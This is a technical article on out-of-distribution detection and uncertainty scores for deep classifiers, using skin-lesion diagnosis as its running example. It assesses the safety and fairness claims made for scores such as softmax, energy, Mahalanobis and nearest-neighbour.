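# Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty in Deep Classifiers: Its Use in Safety-Critical and Fairness-Sensitive Decisions

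## Unfamiliar inputs and the two claims made for uncertainty

A deep classifier is a neural network that assigns each input to one category from a fixed list. For example, it might assign a photograph of a mole to a diagnosis, or a patch of a road scene to "pedestrian" or "sky". It produces a category for any input of the right format, even one unlike anything in its training data. Methods for out-of-distribution (OOD) uncertainty give each input an OOD score, a number that should be high when the input is unlike the training data. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term "OOD detection" to 2017, but engineers were proposing such scores for neural networks in the early 1990s.

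People who build and study these methods make two claims for them. The safety claim is that a high uncertainty score lets a person take over before a bad decision does harm. The fairness claim is that high scores show which groups of people have too few examples in the training data.

Skin-lesion classification illustrates the problem well because one of its standard datasets includes unfamiliar test images. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) released the dataset for a 2019 competition. According to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* (2026), the training set contains 25,331 magnified photographs covering eight diagnoses, including melanoma and the ordinary mole, or nevus. The test set contains 8,238 photographs, of which 2,047 belong to a ninth category, "unknown", that is absent from the training set.

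### From pixels to a diagnosis

Take a network trained on the eight diagnoses. An image enters as a grid of pixel values, and successive layers turn the grid into a shorter list of numbers, the features, which respond to things like border shape and colour pattern. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each diagnosis. These eight sums are the logits. The softmax function then turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_8$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

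$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{8} e^{f_j}}$$

With a logit of 4 for nevus, 2 for melanoma and 0 for each of the other six classes, the classifier gives nevus a probability of 80%, melanoma 11% and the rest about 1.5% each, so it outputs "nevus".

This procedure cannot return "none of the above". The eight probabilities sum to one whatever the image shows, so even a photograph of a coffee cup gets a diagnosis. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a postal-code reader faced with a squashed bug. They also explain that developers cannot simply add a ninth class for everything else, because the network would have to learn that class from examples, and nobody has a collection that covers everything a system might meet.

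The softmax also discards information, because its output depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of −6, −8 and −10 give the same 80% as logits of 4, 2 and 0. An image that matches all eight diagnoses badly can therefore get the same confidence as a textbook mole. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the network's average confidence in the digit it picked was 91%.

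The design relies on the closed-set assumption, which Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe as assuming that test data come from the same distribution as the training data. In dermatology, Combalia and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, found that the top 25 algorithms in the ISIC competition misclassified 47.1% of images from categories absent from their training data as malignant. In a clinic, these errors would lead to many needless biopsies. Some evaluations still omit such images. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2026) excludes all the unknown images and reports results on the remaining 6,191.

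### What counts as unfamiliar

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an OOD input comes from a different one. For the skin classifier, a new nevus photographed in the same clinics with the same equipment is ID. A patch of psoriasis, which is not among the eight diagnoses, is OOD. A nevus photographed with a phone is also OOD, though less obviously.

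Only one of those two OOD images has a correct answer among the eight classes. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines semantic shift as a change in which the test and training classes do not overlap. The psoriasis image is an example, since all eight available answers are wrong. Covariate shift changes the distribution of the images, $P(x)$, but leaves the relation between image and label, $P(y|x)$, unchanged. The phone picture still shows a nevus, so "nevus" is still correct.

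Covariate shift can still greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. *What is AI?* (2020), a review of AI in dermatology, describes a skin-lesion network with a reported area under the curve of 0.91 (1 would be perfect). When researchers tested it on ISIC images from outside its training data, it classified 29 of 100 lesions correctly. The review concludes that the true area under the curve on the new images must have been far lower. Accuracy and area under the curve measure different things, but that conclusion is hard to avoid.

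Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag the phone picture. Yang and colleagues report that most work aims to detect only semantic shift, on the view that a good classifier should cope with new equipment. They make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a developer may want the classifier to answer only on images just like those in the training set. This choice determines which flags count as correct, so two teams can validly grade the same detector differently. Some medical cases fit neither definition neatly. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) lists unseen variants of a disease as a source of shift, alongside image corruption and new scanners. An unusual form of melanoma is still melanoma, so the correct label is available to the network, but the training set contained no examples of that form.

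Researchers also grade OOD inputs by distance from the training data. The coffee cup is far OOD. A skin disease missing from the training data but seen through the same instrument is near OOD, and much harder to detect. Papers use these labels inconsistently. In the benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD images have only semantic shift, and far-OOD images also have an obvious change of style. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) instead counts a pixelated or noisy copy of a familiar image, which has only covariate shift, as near OOD. For a network trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing are near OOD in *OpenOOD* but far OOD in Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026).

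A harder case than either is an OOD input that shares nearly all its features with ID ones, such as the same face with a different expression. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) calls such inputs "adjacent" and argues that the usual benchmarks give no adequate safety guarantee where such overlap occurs. Two lesions on the same arm come close to this if only one is of a type on the classifier's list.

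### Unfamiliar, rare and wrong

Discussions of OOD uncertainty often run together problems that need different remedies.

| Image | Relation to the training data | Right label available? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psoriasis | OOD, semantic shift | No | Refer to a dermatologist |
| Nevus photographed with a phone | OOD, covariate shift | Yes | Check accuracy on phone pictures; retrain or refer if it is poor |
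| Vascular lesion | ID but rare | Yes | More training images |
| Melanoma that looks like a nevus | ID, from a well-covered class | Yes, but the classifier misses it | Failure detection, or a biopsy |

Vascular lesions are one of the rarest classes in the ISIC training set. *Self-Supervision for Medical Image Classification* reports 253 images of them, compared with 12,875 of nevi. They are still in-distribution because the network was trained on them as a class, so it should usually diagnose them, perhaps with less confidence. Psoriasis is not one of the network's eight classes, so the network cannot diagnose it correctly, however well it estimates the eight probabilities.

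Error is also distinct from unfamiliarity. *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions* (2026), a study in emergency departments, reports a wrong prediction with a recorded probability of 1.00 on an image of one of the three conditions the network had trained on. Failure detection means catching such mistakes, whatever distribution the input comes from. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated failure detection and OOD detection as two related problems from the start, though they used the same score for both. The problems only partly overlap, since a network can mislabel an ID image and can label the phone picture correctly.

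Whether a rare input counts as OOD depends partly on the developer. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) used 14,427 cases of 225 skin conditions. They treated the 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each as inliers and the other 199 as outliers. They excluded the test set's outlier conditions from training, so images of those conditions were OOD for the network, although a dermatologist would consider the conditions only uncommon.

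This distinction matters for under-represented groups, whose members may still be ID even though the training set has few examples of them. If a dataset contains few melanomas on dark skin, the correct diagnosis for a dark-skinned patient with melanoma is still among the classifier's possible diagnoses, as it was for the vascular lesion. A detector that works perfectly on psoriasis might therefore not flag this patient. If it does, it may withhold a diagnosis that the classifier got right.

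### Two kinds of uncertainty, and how researchers grade a score

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, set out the distinction that most deep-learning work now uses. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the observations, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, which more data would reduce. When a photograph is so blurred that a melanoma and a nevus look the same, the uncertainty is aleatoric. More blurred photographs would not help, though a biopsy would. The 253 vascular lesions leave epistemic uncertainty because many different networks fit them about equally well and may disagree about the next one.

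Kendall and Gal argue that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs from outside the training data, and that epistemic uncertainty is needed. A softmax probability of 50% does not show which kind is present. Kendall and Gal also argue that large image datasets remove most epistemic uncertainty. This may well be true of a dataset as a whole but not of the regions where it has few examples, and those are the regions that matter for both claims.

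A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 80% of the images to which the skin classifier gives an 80% chance of melanoma should be melanomas. But a perfectly calibrated classifier can be useless. Nevi make up 51% of the ISIC training images, so a classifier that ignored the image and always reported the training proportions, including a 51% chance of nevus, would be perfectly calibrated on data with the same mix. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* points out that even a perfectly calibrated classifier that does use the image can make many confident mistakes. Rudner and Toner stress that good calibration in the laboratory does not guarantee good calibration on data that differ from the training set.

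OOD scores need their own measures. A detector gives each input a score $s(x)$ and flags it as OOD when the score reaches a threshold $\lambda$. (Some papers reverse the sign, so that low scores mean unfamiliar inputs.) The most common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not depend on the threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores as more unusual than a randomly chosen ID input, so random guessing gives 0.5. If the skin detector has an AUROC of 0.8, the unknown image gets the higher score in four out of five random pairs of one unknown and one familiar image.

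AUROC measures only ranking, so a score can have a high AUROC even when the underlying probabilities are badly wrong. The digit network that gave random noise 91% confidence reached an AUROC of 0.90 on the same noise because it gave real digits even higher confidence. A high AUROC also does not rule out errors on individual inputs. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits, tested it on pictures of clothing and got an AUROC of 0.97. Some of the clothing still received very low uncertainty, and some malformed digits, which were rare but in-distribution, received high uncertainty.

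FPR@95 comes closer to what a clinic would experience. It is the share of OOD images that pass as familiar when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID images pass. If the skin detector's FPR@95 were 40%, then on the ISIC test set it would let 819 of the 2,047 unknown images through to a diagnosis, and it would flag and hold back about 310 of the 6,191 familiar ones. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common OOD inputs are, which affects neither measure. A quarter of the images in the ISIC test set are unknown, so about four flags in five would be correct. Among 1,000 patients of whom 20 have a condition absent from the training data, only 12 of the same detector's 61 flags would be correct.

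### The safety claim

The claim predates deep learning. Pomerleau (1992), in *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, proposed using the novelty of an input to judge whether a given network was suitable for the task. Bishop (1993), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, argued that companies were reluctant to use neural networks because nobody could show that the outputs would stay reliable in routine use, and that novel inputs were an important potential source of error. He demonstrated a measure of novelty on the problem of monitoring oil flow in pipelines.

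The modern argument that uncertainty estimates can make classifiers safer dates from 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described a classifier that makes a wrong diagnosis so confidently that no human inspects the case. The paper called for systems that detect when they are performing poorly and then act conservatively or seek human input. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave much the same medical example that year. Rudner and Toner, writing for policymakers, state the hope most plainly, which is that a system will be useful where it performs well and harmless where it does not.

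This first requires the uncertainty score to rise on unfamiliar inputs, including those that resemble the training data. A dermatology detector that flags coffee cups but misses skin diseases absent from its training data would be of little use in clinics, where such unrelated images are rare. Guha Roy and colleagues observed that most earlier detection work in dermatology had concentrated on easy cases such as non-skin images and poor-quality photographs.

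The threshold must then catch the errors that do harm. AUROC and FPR@95 give every OOD image equal weight. A detector could flag every psoriasis patch misclassified as a harmless keratosis, miss a Merkel cell carcinoma (a dangerous cancer outside the eight classes) misclassified as a mole, and still score well on both measures. Guha Roy and colleagues rated each outlier condition as low, medium or high risk, based on the complications it could cause if left untreated, so that they could assess harmful errors separately. Many harmful errors also occur on ID inputs, and a score that responds only to unfamiliarity will not catch them.

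Someone also has to act well on the flag. A doctor needs time to look at the flagged case, and enough information or skill to do better than the classifier. Rudner and Toner warn that uncertainty estimates can create a false sense of confidence. A doctor who relaxes whenever a case isn't flagged may overlook mistakes she would otherwise have caught.

Many arguments for uncertainty estimates omit these steps. Kendall and Gal open with the first death involving an assisted-driving system, in May 2016, when the perception system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They write that the system might have made a better decision if the algorithm had assigned high uncertainty to that error. That is plausible, but it assumes the first step, and the car would still have needed a threshold that triggered in time and a safe action to take.

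### The fairness claim

The same paragraph of Kendall and Gal contains an early form of the fairness claim. Their second example is an image classifier that labelled two African Americans as gorillas, and they again suggest that high uncertainty on the wrong prediction could have prevented the result. Their claim is about catching single errors, and *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) extends it to groups.

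Their argument uses an imagined tool for diagnosing breast cancer. The disease is more common in older patients, so a dataset may contain few young ones. The data then constrain the model too little for young patients, and its error rate for them may be higher. Such a bias, they write, "will manifest itself as epistemic uncertainty". In the procedure they base on this, developers assemble a validation set that matches the patients they expect in use and measure epistemic uncertainty on it. High uncertainty indicates that the training data represent some part of the population badly. The developers then work out which subgroups make up different shares of the training and validation sets, and collect more data accordingly. A deployed system could also run the check continuously and raise an alarm when the population changes.

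*Uncertainty-aware predictive modeling for fair data-driven decisions* (2022) argues that a fair model must be uncertainty-aware, and that people whose classification is uncertain should get a "safe fail option". It applies this idea to profiling job seekers. The paper responds to uncertainty by sparing the individual an automatic decision, whereas Bhatt and colleagues want to repair the dataset.

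Either version depends on the score rising for the group in question. Bhatt and colleagues reason from a scenario, so experiments are needed to show whether real scores behave this way. Their reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since fewer examples leave more models consistent with the data. But if tumours look the same at every age, those models may disagree very little about young patients. A low score is then correct, and the shortage of examples does no harm. The shortage is harmful when young patients' tumours look different and the models all confidently apply the older patients' pattern to them.

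Missing data could raise a group's uncertainty scores, but so could a different scanner at its hospital, intrinsically ambiguous cases, or an unsuitable type of model, which Bhatt and colleagues themselves list as a source of epistemic uncertainty. Some unfairness also doesn't raise epistemic uncertainty at all. Bhatt and colleagues cite an algorithm that used medical spending as a stand-in for illness and so badly underestimated illness among Black patients. More records of the same kind would have reduced the model's uncertainty without correcting this error.

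The procedure also has demanding data requirements. A team that already has a validation set matching its future patients, with ages recorded, can count the young patients directly. If the set includes diagnoses, the team can also measure the classifier's error rate on them. The uncertainty score is therefore useful mainly when those records are missing, either because nobody recorded the relevant attribute or because diagnoses arrive years later. Bhatt and colleagues concede part of this, noting that existing samples are often too small to establish whether a bias exists and that more diverse data can be hard to get.

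The response to uncertainty also has to leave the group better off. Collecting new data and retraining the model may do that. In the meantime, a threshold on the uncertainty score sends young patients to a doctor more often than older ones. This may protect young patients or only make them wait longer, depending on how good the referral is and how often the classifier would have been right about them without it.

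## Scores computed from a single trained classifier

Most OOD scores in use are post-hoc, meaning that they work on an already trained classifier. Their appeal is largely practical. Müller and Hein (2025) point out in *Mahalanobis++* that the best networks are often pretrained on huge datasets that are not all public, so few users could retrain them with OOD detection in mind. Some post-hoc scores use only the logits, while others use the features from the layer just below.

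### Scores from the logits

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested in 2016. The OOD score is the classifier's confidence in its own answer, with the sign reversed:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_k p_k$$

It costs nothing, since the classifier computes the probabilities anyway. But it ignores the overall level of the logits, as the softmax does, and Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, found a further problem on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of those classes look alike. A network that hesitates between two of them splits its probability, so its confidence is low on an image that is perfectly familiar. They proposed the maximum logit instead:

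$$s_{\text{max}}(x) = -\max_k f_k$$

The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses all the logits:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k}$$

The largest logit dominates the sum, so the energy is a smoothed version of the maximum-logit score. Liu and colleagues also derive its relation to softmax confidence, $\log \max_k p_k = E(x) + \max_k f_k$. On familiar images the energy tends to be lower and the largest logit higher, so adding the two cancels part of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. In their example, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, gave almost the same softmax confidence to a CIFAR-10 image (1.0) and a photographed house number (0.99), but the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

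The table below compares the scores for the skin classifier. The first two rows use logits from the earlier examples, and the third is a mole to which the network assigns equal probabilities of nevus and melanoma. In every score column, a lower number means a more unusual image.

| Image | Logits | Maximum probability | Maximum logit | Negative energy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook mole | 4, 2, six at 0 | 0.80 | 4 | 4.22 | 3.71 |
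| Poor match to every class | −6, −8, six at −10 | 0.80 | −6 | −5.78 | 3.71 |
| Nevus or melanoma | 4, 4, six at 0 | 0.47 | 4 | 4.75 | 3.43 |

The maximum logit and the energy both separate the poor match from the textbook mole, unlike the softmax score. They also correctly treat the doubtful mole as ID. For failure detection, though, they are worse than the softmax score, because the classifier is evenly split between nevus and melanoma on that image and only the softmax score clearly flags it. A clinic that switched from softmax to energy might flag more psoriasis images but fewer doubtful moles.

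Hendrycks and colleagues found that the maximum logit made almost no difference to AUROC on CIFAR-10 (0.902 against 0.901), where the classes are distinct. It raised the average AUROC from 0.76 to 0.86 for a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene.

The case for energy is weaker than it first looked. Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, so that rare inputs get high energy. But adding the same constant to every logit of an image leaves the usual training loss unchanged, so training does not directly fix the overall logit level, which energy measures. Whether familiar images get lower energy therefore has to be tested. On Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, replacing the plain softmax score with energy cut the average FPR@95 from 51% to 33%, although AUROC rose by only one point. Müller and Hein later compared scores on 44 ImageNet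 networks and found an average FPR@95 of 53.0% for energy and 52.7% for the plain softmax. On one of these networks, energy failed to flag 91% of OOD images, compared with 61% for the softmax.

The last column of the table shows the score proposed in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which is the average gap between the largest logit and the others. The paper reports that ID and OOD images often have similar mean logits, but that OOD images have flatter ones, with a lower peak and higher values elsewhere. Like the softmax, this score does not depend on the overall level of the logits, so it cannot separate the first two rows. This limitation matters little if ID and OOD images do have similar mean logits in practice.

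An older method gets to nearly the same quantity by another route. ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, first divides every logit by a temperature $T$, often as high as 1,000, before applying the softmax. When $T$ is large, $e^{f/T}$ is close to $1 + f/T$, and for $K$ classes with mean logit $\bar f$ the maximum probability becomes approximately

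$$\max_k p_k \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{\max_k f_k - \bar f}{T}\right)$$

The textbook mole now gets a probability of 0.1254, barely above one in eight. Detection depends on how the scores rank inputs, not on their absolute values. The ranking now follows how far the top logit is above the mean, which is proportional to the average gap.

ODIN's other step changes the image. It computes how the confidence $S$ responds to each pixel and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it:

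$$\tilde{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\left(-\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\right)$$

The method then scores the altered image. Liang and colleagues found that the alteration tends to raise confidence more on ID images than on OOD ones, widening the gap between them. With both steps, FPR@95 on one pairing of CIFAR-10 with other small photographs fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. The method requires a backward pass and a second forward pass for every image, plus two settings to choose. Liang and colleagues chose them using held-out images from each OOD test set, which *Generalized ODIN* (2020) set out to avoid.

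### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a very common kind of classifier, grow more confident rather than less as inputs move away from the training data.

A ReLU network is one whose units output $\max(0, t)$, that is, zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. Each unit is therefore a straight line with one kink, and the whole network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, in each of which every logit is a linear function of the input. Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Because there are finitely many regions, the point $\alpha x$ eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on the logits are

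$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for the region. The gap between any two logits then grows in proportion to $\alpha$, unless their slopes happen to be equal. Softmax confidence depends on these gaps, so in almost every direction it tends to 1. The theorem needs only the condition that no region gives two classes identical slopes $v_k$, and Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this.

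With two classes and a logit gap of $g$, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-g})$. If the gap equals the distance from the training data in some unit, the confidence rises from 0.73 at a distance of 1 to 0.993 at 5 and 0.99995 at 10, even though the evidence for the prediction has not improved.

A high temperature does not remove the problem, since with $T = 1{,}000$ the same confidences appear at a thousand times the distance. The maximum logit and the energy have the same problem. If even one logit has a positive slope in the chosen direction, the largest logit grows without limit and both scores make the input look increasingly familiar. Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training points. Far from those points, the bumps approach zero and the confidence falls to $1/K$.

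Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and so no photograph is arbitrarily far from the training set. The theorem can't be used to estimate how often a skin classifier will be confident about psoriasis. It does remove a common reason for trusting output-based scores, the expectation that confidence will fall on its own as inputs get farther from the training data. Hein and colleagues propose training the network to give low confidence on noise images.

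### Scores from the features

Feature-based scores measure distance explicitly. The best known is the Mahalanobis score of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of an image and $\mu_c$ the average features of the training images in class $c$. Let $\Sigma$ be a covariance matrix that records how features vary around their class averages, pooled over all classes. The score is the distance to the nearest class average, measured in units of that variation:

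$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

If two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, an image 2 units from the nevus average along the first feature scores $2^2/4 = 1$, which is unremarkable. An image 2 units away along the second scores $2^2/0.25 = 16$, because nevi vary much less along that feature.

The formula assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that such a model gives class probabilities of the same form as a softmax classifier's. The assumption is therefore natural, but it may not hold for a given network. Their main results also relied on additions to the formula. With CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD, using the plain distance misclassified 45% of OOD images as ID, compared with 13% for ODIN. Perturbing the input as ODIN does and combining distances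 from several layers reduced the error to 4%. Much later work uses only the plain distance on the final features.

The shared covariance $\Sigma$ reflects rare classes less than common ones, because each class contributes in proportion to its number of training images. On the ISIC data, nevi would supply about 51% of the weight and vascular lesions 1%. If vascular lesions vary in a direction in which nevi do not, many of them will score as unusual even though the network was trained on that class.

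Müller and Hein found that the Gaussian assumption fails badly on many modern networks. One network with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet accepted 58% of the OOD images in the NINCO test set, while a less accurate network accepted 31%. They traced the difference to the length of the feature vector, $\|\phi(x)\|$. On the first network, lengths varied far more than the Gaussian model allows, and images with short feature vectors got low scores whether they were ID or OOD. This explains why the plain score can accept a single-colour image on some networks. Such an image triggers little activity in the network, so its feature vector is short.

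Their fix, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature vector by its length before computing anything:

$$\hat\phi(x) = \phi(x) / \|\phi(x)\|_2$$

On the problem network, the 58% fell to 31%. Across the 44 networks and five OOD datasets, the average FPR@95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and only three networks failed to improve. The false alarms also spread more evenly across classes. At the 95% threshold, the wrongly flagged ID images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes with the plain score and from 728 with normalised features. The spread was still uneven, since the other 272 classes had no false alarms.

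Normalising the features has a theoretical drawback. A ReLU network's features are piecewise linear, so the plain Mahalanobis distance normally grows without limit along Hein and colleagues' straight line, as it should. The normalised distance stops growing because the direction of the feature vector approaches a limit. For real images, the evidence from the 44 networks matters more than this drawback.

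The nearest-neighbour score drops the Gaussian assumption altogether. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, store the normalised features of the training images and measure the distance from a new image to the $k$-th closest of them:

$$s_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \|\hat\phi(x) - \hat\phi(x_{(k)})\|_2$$

Normalisation was essential here too. Without it, Sun and colleagues' FPR@95 on ImageNet was 61 points higher. When classes differ in size, $k$ must be chosen carefully. They used $k = 1{,}000$ on ImageNet, which has roughly that many images per class. With the same $k$ on the ISIC data, at least 747 of a new vascular lesion's 1,000 nearest neighbours would belong to other diagnoses, because the training set holds only 253 vascular lesions. The lesion would look distant however typical it was, a problem that a small $k$ avoids.

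Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, describe the choice between the two distances as a trade-off. The Mahalanobis score compresses the training set into a few averages and one matrix, but it relies on rigid assumptions. The nearest-neighbour score adapts to data of any shape, but it requires storing the reference features and updating an index of them as the data change. Neither takes much computation by the standards of deep learning. Sun and colleagues timed the softmax and energy scores at 7.0 milliseconds per ImageNet image, the nearest-neighbour score at 10.3 and the Mahalanobis score at 35.8. When they kept only 1% of the training images, the nearest-neighbour score took 7.0 milliseconds and detected OOD images about as well as it did with all of them.

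The last column below gives the average FPR@95 that Müller and Hein measured on their 44 networks.

| Score | What it uses | What it needs beyond the classifier's output | Average FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Probabilities | Nothing | 52.7% |
| Maximum logit | Logits | Nothing | 49.0% |
| Energy | Logits | Nothing | 53.0% |
| ODIN | Probabilities and their gradient | A backward pass, a second forward pass, two settings | Not tested |
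| Mahalanobis | Features | Class averages and a covariance matrix | 42.5% |
| Mahalanobis++ | Direction of the features | Class averages and a covariance matrix | 34.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | Direction of the features | Stored features of training images | 48.9% |

These averages hide a lot of variation, and I would not read the table as a ranking that carries over to a new network.

Sun and colleagues tested a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet and found that the Mahalanobis score let through far more OOD images than the energy score (87% against 58%). Müller and Hein, using another ResNet-50 and other OOD datasets, found that Mahalanobis let through far fewer (50% against 96%). The type of OOD image matters just as much. In Sun and colleagues' test, the nearest-neighbour score let through 11% of texture images and 78% of photographs of places.

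### What the scores measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in an ICML position paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, that a better formula of this kind will not solve the problem. A logit-based score measures how unsure the network is about which of its labels to assign, and a feature-based score measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. Neither is the probability that the image came from a different distribution. They support the argument with many experiments.

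They argue against feature-based scores because training optimizes a network to separate its own classes, so it need not learn features that don't help with that. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. They then tested it on dogs. The training task had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and the features of the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Similarly, a skin classifier need not learn to detect the silvery scale of psoriasis unless scale helps separate the eight diagnoses it was trained on.

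A network trained on only three classes has very little to learn, so the dog experiment is an extreme case. To test larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish features of ImageNet images from features of OOD images, then tested this "oracle" on held-out images. A real detector has no labelled OOD examples to learn from, so they treat the oracle's remaining error as a lower bound on the error of every feature-based score. The largest network they tried was a vision transformer (ViT-G/14 DINOv2) pretrained on internet-scale data. Using this network's features, the oracle's AUROC was still more than five points below perfect on ImageNet-OOD, whose images belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

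This error may not be irreducible, because the oracle can only draw a flat boundary, whereas the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores draw curved ones that could in principle separate images the oracle cannot. The five-point shortfall is also modest. The gap between the oracle and the scores people can use in practice is a more serious problem. Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis score to the combinations of features that best separated ID from OOD images, which raised its AUROC on four ImageNet networks by more than ten points on average. But the combinations that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on other OOD datasets. The network therefore often contains the information a detector needs, but the developer cannot know which part to use without knowing what the OOD inputs will be.

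Logit-based scores make some ID images look OOD and some OOD images look ID. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, and the network is rightly unsure which label to give. Li and colleagues used the scores to separate these ambiguous ID images from ImageNet-OOD and got an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which match no ImageNet class, as about ordinary ID images. Across 14 ImageNet networks and three OOD datasets, the softmax score had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, and the maximum logit, the energy and the entropy of the probabilities each averaged above 60%.

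One of their examples is less convincing. They took a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tested it on SNLI, a similar dataset built from image captions. About 95% of the captions passed as familiar. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so this is covariate shift, and the model may well classify those inputs correctly. Accepting them is an error only if the aim is to flag every change in the data.

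Li and colleagues themselves think this is often the wrong aim. Developers design networks to give the same answer when an object moves within the frame or the picture is a little noisy, so the outputs of a network that succeeds will show few signs of covariate shift.

### Outliers in training, an extra class and generative models

If a classifier has no reason to learn what OOD inputs look like, an obvious response is to show it some. In outlier exposure, the developer adds a second term to the training loss:

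$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[\ell(f(x'), u)\right]$$

The first term rewards correct labels on ID images. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, rewards equal probabilities for all classes ($u$) on a collection of outliers.

This works very well on benchmarks. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 network with outliers from a collection of 80 million small web images. Average FPR@95 fell to 8.5% with ordinary outlier exposure and to 3.3% with a version that separates the energies of ID images and outliers. The test images came from other datasets, so the network had not memorised them, but most were still photographs of everyday things.

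Li and colleagues also found that outlier exposure improved detection on most datasets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers they used. It also reduced accuracy on images with covariate shift by more than 10%, because the network had learned to be unsure about a broad range of unusual pictures. A skin classifier trained this way might catch more cases of psoriasis but misclassify more phone photographs.

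Another option is to add an "unknown" class, which Rudner and Toner warned would need examples of everything. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the unknown class, since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In dermatology, textbooks list the diseases a classifier leaves out, so a developer could at least collect examples of the common ones, but there is no such list for what a self-driving car might encounter.

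Generative models seem to promise a more principled solution. They learn the density $p(x)$ of the training images directly, so a detector could flag images with low density. Li and colleagues object that a low density is not the same as a high probability of being OOD. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\text{OOD} \mid x) \propto \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the density of all the inputs the system meets. A model of the training data says nothing about the numerator. Suppose ID inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ID data rates −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although an input at −2 almost certainly belongs to the ID group. Its AUROC is 0.86. Simply ranking inputs from left to right gives 0.92, and a generative model produces that ranking only if its centre is moved absurdly far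 to the left, where it fits the ID data terribly.

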